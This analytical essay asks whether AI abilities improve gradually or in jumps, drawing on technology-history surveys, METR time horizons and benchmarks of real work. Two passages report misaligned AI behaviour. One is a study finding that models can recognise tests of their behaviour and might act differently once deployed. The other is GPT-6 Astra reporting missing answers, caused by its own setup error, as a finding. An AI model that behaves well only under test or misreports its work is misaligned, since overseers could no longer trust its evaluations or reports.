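Astral Codex Ten presents a graph of British economic output as one smooth exponential curve, with no visible break at the Industrial Revolution. But output can't have grown at a constant rate for very long. At 2% a year, it would have grown about 400-million-fold in a thousand years, so the medieval economy would have been far too small to feed anybody. Growth must have sped up at some point, though possibly without a jump.

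Suppose growth rises evenly from 0.5% to 2.5% a year over a century. (These are round numbers, not estimates for Britain.) Output grows about 4.4-fold, compared with 1.6-fold if growth had stayed at 0.5%. In the last year, output rises as much as it would in five years at 0.5%. By AI Impacts' method, that is a jump of four years, which is too small to count. With figures for only the start, middle and end of the century, the same method would give a jump of 50 years, because the second half would contain about 100 years of progress at the first half's rate.

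*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* makes a similar point about the world economy. Economic output over the last 10,000 years fits a single accelerating curve, but the Industrial Revolution appears sudden on a scale of millennia.

AI Impacts could not establish that the printing press caused a clear jump in the number of books, partly because the data points are 50 or 100 years apart. But the doubling time of western European book production fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the press appeared.

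### What these figures can say about AI

Because AI Impacts looked for trends that might jump, its figure of 32% is at best an upper limit for technologies in general. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by using 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that was not compiled with jumps in mind. He judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big (24% of the list) and guessed that about four, or roughly one technology in ten, would count as large and robust under AI Impacts' stricter rules. His choice of cases is less biased than AI Impacts', but his measurements are less careful because he relied mostly on encyclopedia articles and his own judgement.

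Those percentages cover a technology's whole recorded history. On average, each of AI Impacts' trends had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, or about 1% per decade. But a jump could matter on many measures of AI, such as skill at hacking, persuasion or AI research. If there were 20 such measures, each with a 1% chance of jumping per decade, and they were independent, the chance that at least one would jump within a decade would be about 18%. They are not independent, since the same models do all these things, so the chance at that 1% rate would be lower.

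Counting jumps in years also makes them look small in a field that moves quickly. A commenter on Sempere's post imagined a secret American project spending about $1 trillion on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. At the rate AI projects were then growing, that lead amounted to slightly less than four years. AI Impacts would not have counted it as even a moderate jump, yet a company four years ahead of its competitors could be very dangerous. Evidence that 100-year jumps are rare is therefore weak evidence about jumps of two or three years, which could be enough to disrupt plans for AI safety.

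The survey also leaves out the jump from zero when a new kind of thing first appears. As with the width of the first aeroplane, such a jump matters only if it also moves some broader measure. If a new device improves steadily and overtakes the old ones, the broader record starts to rise faster but need not jump. It does jump if something else kept the new device from counting towards the record until it was already far ahead, as lack of range did with aeroplanes.

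Reliability could matter for AI in the way that range did for aeroplanes. A system might work 100 times faster than people for years but make too many mistakes to finish a job alone, and then become reliable enough. But people can often fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, while an aeroplane that could fly only halfway to Ireland was no use to a passenger. The comparison therefore fits best where people can't or won't fill those gaps.

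Researchers disagree about whether AI belongs with these technologies. AI Impacts found no convincing reason to think a large jump is more likely in AI than in other technologies, but considers the question open. Neither of its two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had a jump of more than ten years, although the image data went back only two years. Yudkowsky prefers to compare AI with the step from apes to people. Sempere raised his estimate of the chance of a jump in AI to about 30%, with a 2% chance per year if a jump happens at all, and said he had no principled way of choosing those numbers. None of the technologies in either list could take over the work of improving itself, and Sempere noted that the historical rate might apply only while humans do the research.

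### Measures chosen in hindsight

Yudkowsky complains that people can always find a smooth trend in hindsight, just as they can always find a precursor. In an exchange that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he called the gradualist argument a "shell game". He said that the abilities people notice jump around, but gradualists point to some underlying number that rose smoothly and conclude that the abilities will too.

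Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose intelligence triples every year, on a scale that nobody at the time knows how to measure. When it goes from 5 to 15, the only result is a paper in a minor journal. When it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. Historians who later discover the scale will see the same growth rate in both years, but people living through those years could not have used it to prepare.

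A commenter on Sempere's post objected further by asking whether progress in large ships was gradual from the Aztecs' point of view. Sempere replied that he had not dismissed jumps just because they were made up of gradual steps. He counted radar as a jump, even though it went through many versions during the Second World War, each somewhat better than the last. He did so because the whole development was so fast and German submarines became much less effective.

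The objection is weaker against the AI Impacts survey than against a single smooth graph. The researchers were looking for measures that jumped, so any bias in their choices should have produced too many jumps. It is strong against the graph of British output, because a weaver who lost his living to a power loom would have learned little from the national total. The objection also applies to the choice of curve, as the *Great Eastern* shows.

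### How well betting on trends has worked

The natural reply is to choose the measures beforehand. Christiano said he was happy to assume gradual change and predict how many jobs AI does, how much people pay for it or how it scores on any existing test. He said Yudkowsky should propose other measures if he thought these were the wrong ones. Christiano expected forecasters who extend existing trends to do better than those who expect breaks.

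The survey gives this some support. On average, only 1.4% of new data points in a trend were large, robust jumps, so a forecaster who never predicted one would have been right nearly every time. But that forecaster would have missed the jumps that contributed 14% of the progress in the average trend.

Forecasts about AI are a more direct test, but few have set the two approaches against each other. In 2021, Christiano thought Yudkowsky's views had done badly at predicting 2015 to 2020, while Yudkowsky thought events in those years had gone even further in his direction than he had expected. Neither had written down enough predictions beforehand to settle the disagreement. Their later bet on the mathematics olympiad did not settle it either, because that field had hardly any trend to extend.

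In Todd's results, extending the recent trend gave better forecasts than expecting a slowdown, but this doesn't show that it works better than expecting a sudden leap. However, if METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic is right, a forecaster who had extended the company's historical rate would have missed a trend break.

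## Whether abilities appear suddenly in tests of AI models

Researchers can put the same questions to every new AI model, so tests give a more detailed record of progress than the history of ships or explosives does. It contains many sudden jumps. Some disappear when researchers score the same answers differently, but others are harder to dismiss.

### Jumps that depend on the scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, lists dozens of abilities that appeared suddenly as models got larger. It calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example is simple arithmetic. The smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost every sum wrong, but accuracy rose sharply in the version with 13 billion parameters, the numbers that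 training adjusts. Google's LaMDA showed the same jump at 68 billion. A dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a test asks for eight-digit products and accepts an answer only if every digit is right. If each new model gets ten percentage points more of the digits right than the last, and errors in different digits are independent, then models that get 70%, 80% and 90% of the digits right will score about 6%, 17% and 43% on the test.

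| Model | Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.4% |
| Second | 60% | 1.7% |
| Third | 70% | 6% |
| Fourth | 80% | 17% |
| Fifth | 90% | 43% |
| Sixth | 100% | 100% |

The models improve in a straight line when scored with partial credit, but all-or-nothing scoring makes the same improvement look like a long period of no progress followed by a sudden jump. A short test makes this worse. With 100 questions, the first model will most likely get none right, and its makers may conclude that it can't multiply at all, even though it would get about 39 right out of 10,000.

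Schaeffer and his co-authors found both effects in GPT-3's arithmetic. When they scored each answer by how close it came to the right one, the jump became a steady improvement, and when they used more questions, even the small models did better than chance. In a large public collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also deliberately created jumps in image-recognition programs by scoring them harshly.

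But all-or-nothing scoring is often the right kind. A payment goes to the wrong person if one of the eight digits in the account number is wrong, and a program that attacks a computer may do nothing if one address in it is wrong. The jump in usefulness is real here, and partial credit can only help people predict it. Someone who had tracked the correct digits through the first three models, and knew how long the answers were, could have predicted the rest of the table. For most kinds of work, nobody knows what to track in place of correct digits.

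Later research also found some thresholds that remain when tests give partial credit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. On several exams, models of different sizes did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about the same value, and only then began to improve, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

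*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an abrupt change within single training runs. Early in training, models quite suddenly develop a mechanism for spotting a pattern earlier in a text and continuing it, and their predictions improve unusually fast at the same time. The change happens so early that any finished model is long past it. Real thresholds therefore exist inside these systems, but the best-documented ones are small, and nobody has shown that a dangerous ability depends on one.

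### How METR measures longer tasks

Most tests are informative for only a short time. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that a test can't distinguish a bad model from a terrible one when both score 0%, or a good model from a superb one when both score 100%. Models pass through the useful middle range so quickly that a single test can't show whether progress is speeding up. Two remedies are to combine many tests into an index and to put tasks of very different difficulty on a common scale.

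METR uses the time that people need. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the resulting measure, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and computer security to do each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and a computer checks the results. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures, which can be written as

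chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

With b at 1, a model with a horizon of one hour has an 11% chance of finishing an eight-hour task. Each time the horizon doubled, that chance would rise, to 20%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 80% and 89%. At four months per doubling, these six doublings would take two years, so the success rate across eight-hour tasks would rise gradually, without any threshold.

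The smooth curve averages over many tasks, and success on any one of them can change much more sharply. METR looked at the results of GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that needed just one of those tasks done might find that one model was useless for it and that the next never failed.

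The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model can run by itself. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a day's work in any job, because the people METR times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, and the tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that figures from OpenAI and Google for their own internal work imply horizons dozens of times shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart.

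### A change of pace in 2024

When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, it found the same long-run growth as before but faster recent growth. The figures below come from its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except those in the last column, which are calculated from the column before it.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
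|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 on | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 on | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| From 2024 on | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

This looks like a break in the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought an eight-hour horizon was plausible by August 2025, because companies were training much larger models and using far more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The actual horizon was about two hours, according to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had produced somewhat faster progress but no very large jump.

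*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, expected the faster pace to be temporary. Companies at first used little of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase it tenfold cheaply, but they can't keep doing so once reinforcement learning takes up much of the budget. The post's best guess was a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Even so, two years at the faster pace would have left models with time horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied.

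The size of the break depends on treating every doubling of task length as equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 models to estimate how much harder tasks get for AI as they take people longer. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model that improved steadily would seem to improve quickly over the first range and then slow down.

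Models' horizons instead grew faster over time. On the revised tasks, the horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It doubled about every six months between the first two models, mostly in the easy stretch, and in under four months between the last two. If Fithian is right, the underlying ability sped up more than the horizon did. But this comparison uses only three models, and each horizon estimate could be wrong by a factor of two.

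Other choices in the analysis affect the estimated time horizons more than their trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the people METR timed were consistently fast or slow for their profession, all the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. Including people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

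### Why the time horizon is becoming harder to measure

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her January 2026 forecast that AI models would reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, up from five. Within weeks, Cotra decided that her forecast was much too low. However, the 95% confidence interval for the new model's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

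At a doubling time of 131 days, going from five hours to 12 should take five and a half months, so the central estimate put Opus 4.6 about three months ahead of the trend. It would have been more than a year ahead at the top of the interval and barely better than its predecessor at the bottom. David Rein of METR, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, warned that "extremely noisy" was meant literally. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that at 80% success Opus 4.6 was close to the existing trend. The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that the test shows a clear trend over several years but can't reliably tell one model from the next. The test is therefore poorly suited to detecting a step change when it happens.

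The estimates are this uncertain because the models can now do nearly all the tasks in the test. Most of the tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The revised set had 31 longer tasks, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. METR now warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable. Longer tasks are slow and expensive to add, since somebody has to spend weeks on each one to find out how long it takes.

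This is a problem for anyone looking for a threshold, because one may plausibly lie among the longest tasks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a common expectation that growth in the horizon will speed up. Once an AI can plan and correct its own mistakes well enough for work that takes weeks, it may need little more for work that takes months.

Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon would then become infinite after 40 months, without a jump at any point. After five doublings, a little over 16 months in, it would have grown 32-fold, compared with 17-fold if every doubling had taken four months. Those figures differ by less than a factor of two, while the interval for Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of 12, so METR could have been measuring the accelerating trend without being able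 to tell it from the steady one.

METR's update of November 2026 tries to deal with the shortage. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models' ability has kept growing exponentially on tasks where a computer can check the result. They did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

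Those results are consistent with judgement improving slowly, in which case it will hold back the automation of research for years. But judgement may also be improving quickly from a low level, as in the multiplication example, where early models got nearly every whole answer wrong. Because a verdict of "not useful" is all-or-nothing, METR would need a graded score for how nearly useful a design is, repeated over several generations of models, to tell the two apart.

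### Tests that start near zero

The ARC Prize Foundation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so AI scores on each of its tests start near zero. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of small games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People could solve every game, but the best AI models scored under 1%. On the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and later models scored much higher.

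When scores on a test start this low, they can seem to jump suddenly even if models improve steadily. Suppose a model's odds of success double every month, starting from a score of 1%. The score will be 2% after one month, then 4%, 7%, 14%, 24%, 39%, 56% and 72%. Someone who saw only the first and last scores would see a leap, although the odds grew at the same rate throughout. The starting score also gives little information, because a model that is close to working out the games and one that is nowhere near could both score under 1%.

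A model's score also depends on the software that gives it tools and instructions. When METR moved its tests to new software, it ran GPT-4o on the same tasks in both versions and measured a horizon of 9.2 minutes in the old one and 6 minutes in the new one. Both figures are uncertain, but a task-by-task comparison confirmed that the model did better in the old version.

A larger gap would worry anyone relying on tests for warning. Suppose a model scores 60% on the standard version of a test and 90% with a set-up adapted to the model. Someone who ran only the standard version would wrongly conclude that the model could not do many of the tasks. Engineers can write a better set-up in days, so a model's measured ability can jump long after training.

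These games test something close to Patel's proposed measure of general learning, how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. They are therefore a natural place to look for the missing piece that Yudkowsky and Soares described. A leap in scores on these games would be better evidence of a new general skill if other tests showed a leap at about the same time. In METR's November 2026 update, ability on longer tasks with checkable results was still following an exponential trend.

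### The wave of mathematical results

Mathematicians keep lists of open problems, some of them decades old, which can serve as a test of AI although nobody designed them for that purpose. In 2026 AI helped to resolve several of these problems, including the Jacobian conjecture, which was on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century. According to METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to it in dimensions three and above. A single counterexample is enough to refute a conjecture, but AI also produced long proofs that year.

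Progress on another famous problem, the Riemann hypothesis, can be measured as a percentage. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that certain points of a function, called its zeros, all lie on one line. Norman Levinson proved in 1974 that at least a third of them do, and by 2020 mathematicians had raised the proven share to about 42%. In August 2026 an Anthropic model raised it to more than 66%, as Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) recount in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. At the pace of 1974 to 2020, that gain would have taken over a century, so it would count as a large jump by AI Impacts' method.

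Steadily improving AI could still produce such a jump, for the same reason that aeroplanes did in the record of Atlantic crossings. An AI that can prove only what mathematicians have already proved adds nothing to the record, however fast it is improving. The famous problems that remain open are also all at least slightly too hard for the mathematicians who tried them, because people have already solved the easier ones. AI will solve none of them while it is below the level of those mathematicians, and may solve many soon after it passes that level.

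Suppose there are 100 open problems, and that once AI passes the human level, each year of progress lets it solve half of those that remain. It will solve 29 in the first six months, 21 in the next six and 15 in the six after that. Steady progress of this kind therefore produces the most results at first and fewer in each later half-year. If the number solved per half-year keeps growing instead, AI's ability is probably accelerating, or companies are spending much more on using it.

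Spending has grown. The Anthropic model's work on the zeros involved about 60 subagents and 31 million tokens of mathematics (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). The following month, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to prove that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, and one outside estimate was that a customer would have paid several million dollars for the run. OpenAI later said that the same model had resolved more than 100 further open problems. When one model produces so many results, its release is enough to cause a spike in the record of solved problems.

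A spike in discoveries by AI can begin when people start asking for them, after models are already able to make them. Gusev and Bernal Neira, researchers at Purdue University, told groups of ordinary coding agents to make progress in areas such as optimisation and thermodynamics, and gave them no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written so much that the two researchers estimated a full review would take them months. Some of the results came from a model that had been on public sale for almost two months.

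### Why discoveries sped up in some fields and not in others

If general ability had crossed one threshold, discoveries should have accelerated in many fields at about the same time. In August 2026, METR looked for this in public records of security flaws, mathematical results and improvements to algorithms, and found a sharp rise in security flaws.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in all of 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 |
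|---|---|---|
| cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| OpenSSL, a library for encryption | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

The evidence in mathematics was weaker at that point. The number of new papers in combinatorics had doubled between January and July, but only three problems from well-known lists had been solved with AI that year. METR noted that none of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved since the early 2000s. OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result within four weeks. Gusev and Bernal Neira conclude more generally that later models can achieve what an earlier model has been measured doing, but that a limit measured on one model is evidence only about that model on that date.

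METR found no clear acceleration in seven data series on the efficiency of algorithms. Stockfish, a leading chess program, has gained an average of about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013, and its pace has not changed. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI had made five credited contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. An AI system set a record in a similar contest for image recognition, cutting the time by about 23%, but earlier records in that contest had been beaten by as much.

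METR calls this last finding somewhat puzzling, because AI companies have announced many efficiency gains from their own tools. It suggests several possible reasons for the differences between fields. People may have spent far more on looking for security flaws, and in April Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use of its models for finding and fixing them. AI may be better at some kinds of discovery than others. Companies may also keep their best algorithms secret, which would make the public record misleading in the area that matters most for AI speeding up its own development.

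The uneven pattern counts against a single threshold of general ability that changes everything at once. It fits a steady rise in ability that passes the best human work at a different date in each field, but that explanation would also fit nearly any other order of events. It would gain support if AI contributions to algorithms followed the same course as those to mathematics, with a few minor ones for a while and then many in quick succession. Records like Stockfish's are a good way to check this, because people chose the measure years before AI had any part in it.

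### What a test can reveal about a dangerous threshold

A series of graded tests, given to every new model with a good set-up, can show an ability approaching a chosen level and can rule out a leap in that ability between one model and the next. The tests can't show how much the last few points matter, because scores rank models but a gain from 60% to 70% need not mean the same as a gain from 80% to 90%, and may mean very little outside the test. The time horizon is better in this respect because hours of work are meaningful in themselves, although Fithian found that equal multiples of time are not equal increases in difficulty.

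Tests are weakest at detecting the kind of AI Yudkowsky worried about, one that behaves well until it is sure it can get away with behaving otherwise. METR's *Notes* summarise a November 2026 study in which Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used AI agents to examine 19 tests of whether models behave as intended and 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the surroundings look fake or the task looks like a trap. A model that recognises a test of its behaviour could pass and then act differently afterwards, so good results on such tests become less reassuring as models improve.

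A dangerous ability can also rise sharply without a sharp rise in harm. In the first half of 2026, 45% more security flaws were disclosed than in the previous six months, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck that METR quotes. The number that attackers were known to have exploited rose by only 10%. Attackers often take months or years to exploit a flaw, so exploitation may still rise by as much as disclosures did.

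## Trials of AI on real work tasks

The tests described so far mostly cover programming, puzzles and mathematics, which are a small part of what people do for pay. Researchers have also given AI tasks from ordinary jobs and asked people to judge the results by the standards of paid work. These trials bear more directly on whether AI will become able to take over work suddenly or gradually, though they don't measure how much employers use it.

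### Crashing waves and rising tides

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways AI could become able to do people's work. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a narrow group of tasks to nearly always succeeding, so the workers who do those tasks get little warning. In a rising tide, AI improves somewhat at almost everything at once, and workers can see the change coming over several years.

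The researchers, from MIT's FutureTech group, took their tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. It lists 18,786 tasks. GPT-4 selected the 63% for which it estimated that AI could save a worker at least a tenth of the time, which removed most physical work. GPT-5 then wrote specific examples of each task, about 150 words long, with all the information needed to do it. For example, an entry about handling complaints might become a specific customer's complaint.

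Language models wrote answers of up to 700 words. The graders were people in the United States with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each grader first confirmed that an example was realistic and typical of the job, then graded answers from five models without being told that AI had written them. Graders also estimated how long the task would take a person.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
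| 1–3 | Not useful, needs substantial or complete rework |
| 4–6 | Useful after editing |
| 7 | Just good enough to use unchanged |
| 8 | As good as an average worker's |
| 9 | Better than an average worker's |

In the main results, a grade of 7 or more counts as success. These results cover more than 6,000 tasks, over 60,000 grades and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Across all the models, 60% of answers were good enough to use, 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Success ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the trial covered only the parts of the work that can be done in writing.

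On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the best models succeeded about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continues, models will succeed at most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

### What the slope shows

To tell waves from tides, Mertens and colleagues looked at how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. They fitted the curve

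ln(odds of success) = α + β × log10(task length)

where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The slope, β, came out at −0.27, which means that making a task ten times longer cuts the odds by about a quarter. When the researchers fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data on programming and research tasks, the slope was −1.08, which cuts the odds by about two thirds.

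The table shows what each slope implies for a model that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks.

| Task length | Success with a slope of −0.27 | Success with a slope of −1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 57% | 75% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 43% | 25% |
| 100 hours | 37% | 10% |

If a model's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, the model does most short tasks and fails most long ones, so each improvement matters most for tasks near the limit of its ability. As models improve, that limit moves to longer tasks. If the success rate falls only gradually, there is no clear limit, and an improvement helps with tasks of every length.

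Newer models in the study outperformed older ones by about the same amount at every task length, which is consistent with a "rising tide" of gradual improvement. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on short tasks. In half of the 22 job families, the researchers could not distinguish the slope of performance against task length from zero, though some of those families had few grades.

The flat slope also makes the time horizon a misleading measure of progress on this kind of work. Because task length hardly affects difficulty, a slightly better model can do much longer tasks at the same success rate. The study estimates that the length of task models could do at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which is almost a 50-fold increase over 15 months. In that time, success on tasks of any given length rose by only about ten percentage points. Mertens and colleagues therefore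 prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, which was 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

### What a flat slope can miss

A flat slope rules out only waves that move from short tasks to long ones. Suppose half the tasks at every length involve reading a diagram, and AI can do all the others. Its success rate is then 50% at every length. If a new model can read diagrams, the rate rises to 100% at every length. The slope is zero both before and after, even though half of all tasks have just become possible.

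The study's results over time are better evidence against a jump of that size. Success rose fairly steadily from one quarter to the next, and newer models improved by similar amounts in most job families. But the averages could still hide jumps in single tasks. Only five of the 41 models answered each example, so nobody could track one example across a long series of models. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at others of similar length, which shows that a smooth average can hide large differences between tasks.

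The form of the tasks may also have flattened the slope. Mertens and colleagues suggest that METR's tasks give a steeper slope because they are mostly programming problems with definite answers. However, the slope for computing and mathematical jobs in their own study was −0.29, almost the same as for work in general. The tasks in those jobs would take a person 20 hours on average, but the model only had to write a short text for a grader to read. In METR's tests a computer usually runs the result, so one mistake that a reader could easily miss can make a long program fail.

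The researchers checked some other explanations for why the slope was flatter than in METR's data. They argue that the word limit should have hurt long tasks most, which would have made the slope steeper, and most answers were well under the limit anyway. Errors in the graders' time estimates could flatten the slope, but a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference.

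The choice of tasks is a bigger problem for judging progress towards full automation. The study excluded tasks that GPT-4 rated as ones AI could hardly help with, then used GPT-5 to remove examples that needed anything besides a written answer. Real work often includes finding out what the customer wants, opening the right files and asking a colleague. The study can show AI gradually improving at tasks that suit it, but it provides little evidence about the tasks most likely to be automated last.

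Its standard of success is also low. A grade of 7 means a manager would barely accept the answer, and even by that standard the best models reached 80% success only on tasks of about five minutes or less. An employer who can't tell the good answers from the bad would still have to pay someone to check them all. In the projection for 2030, models still fail 3 to 12 of every hundred attempts, and Mertens and colleagues think near-perfect work at the level of an average worker might take until 2035.

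They call these dates an upper bound on the speed of progress, because companies may not be able to keep increasing computing power so quickly. But the newest model in the study came out in August 2025, and trials of whole projects since then have shown much faster gains.

### Whole projects

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at more than 6,000 hours of professional work. Scale AI, which built the test with the Center for AI Safety, gives a median of about 11.5 hours and $200 per project. The AI receives the client's instructions and files and must produce finished work. Human judges compare this work with a paid professional's and count it as a success only if a client would find it at least as good.

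When the test came out in October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. The later scores below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Model | Projects done to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
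| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last score, from November 2026, is close to the earlier trend, although it is almost twice the previous score and so looks like a sudden jump. In October 2025 the best agent failed 39 times for each success. Within eight months this had fallen to about 5 failures per success, and by November 2026 to 1.4. The odds of success rose about sevenfold in the first eight months and almost fourfold in the next five, which is nearly the same rate of growth. At that rate, success on a task would rise from 10% to 90% in about 16 months, compared with about 12 years at the pace Mertens and colleagues measured.

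Better test set-ups explain some of the rise. For its tests of Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety gave models up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. Earlier models might have scored higher with the same help.

AI's success rate on whole projects can also rise much faster than its success rate on the parts, as with the 100-step jobs described earlier. If a project has 20 parts and AI's chance of getting each one right rises from 83% to 91% and then to 96%, its chance of getting all 20 right rises from 2% to 15% and then to 44%. That gain of 13 percentage points on each part, not far from what the MIT study measured over 15 months, would be enough to produce a rise like the one in the table.

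The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer. It would have fallen if the only difference were that longer projects had more parts that could go wrong. AI took minutes to finish some digital art and programming projects that would have taken a person hours, but failed at jobs that take a person less time, such as transcribing music. This supports the MIT study's finding that length is a poor guide to difficulty outside programming, but only weakly, because even Fable 5 had succeeded at only about 38 projects.

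Depending on the test, AI can seem either to have crossed an important threshold in matching human ability or to have barely started. OpenAI's GDPval test compares AI's work with experts' work on tasks from 44 occupations. GPT-5.2 had matched the experts by February 2026, according to Epoch AI, but the same model completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Even a perfect score on either test would not show that AI could do a whole job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the tasks in both tests are well defined and fairly self-contained. Someone has already decided what needs doing, written it down and collected the files.

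Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, has tried to include more of that surrounding work by testing models on its own staff's tasks. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a trial of six models on 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that those two models, tested in a later round, did not meet the standard either.

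Some of the failures were serious. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. An employee who did that would have to repeat the experiment, however well they had written the rest of the report.

### Work that is easy to check

AI has advanced much further on large software engineering (SWE) tasks whose results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that by March 2026, publicly available models could complete half of such tasks that would take a person between a month and several years, if the tasks required few new ideas. That is about 20 times METR's time horizon. The author had expected it to be about four times.

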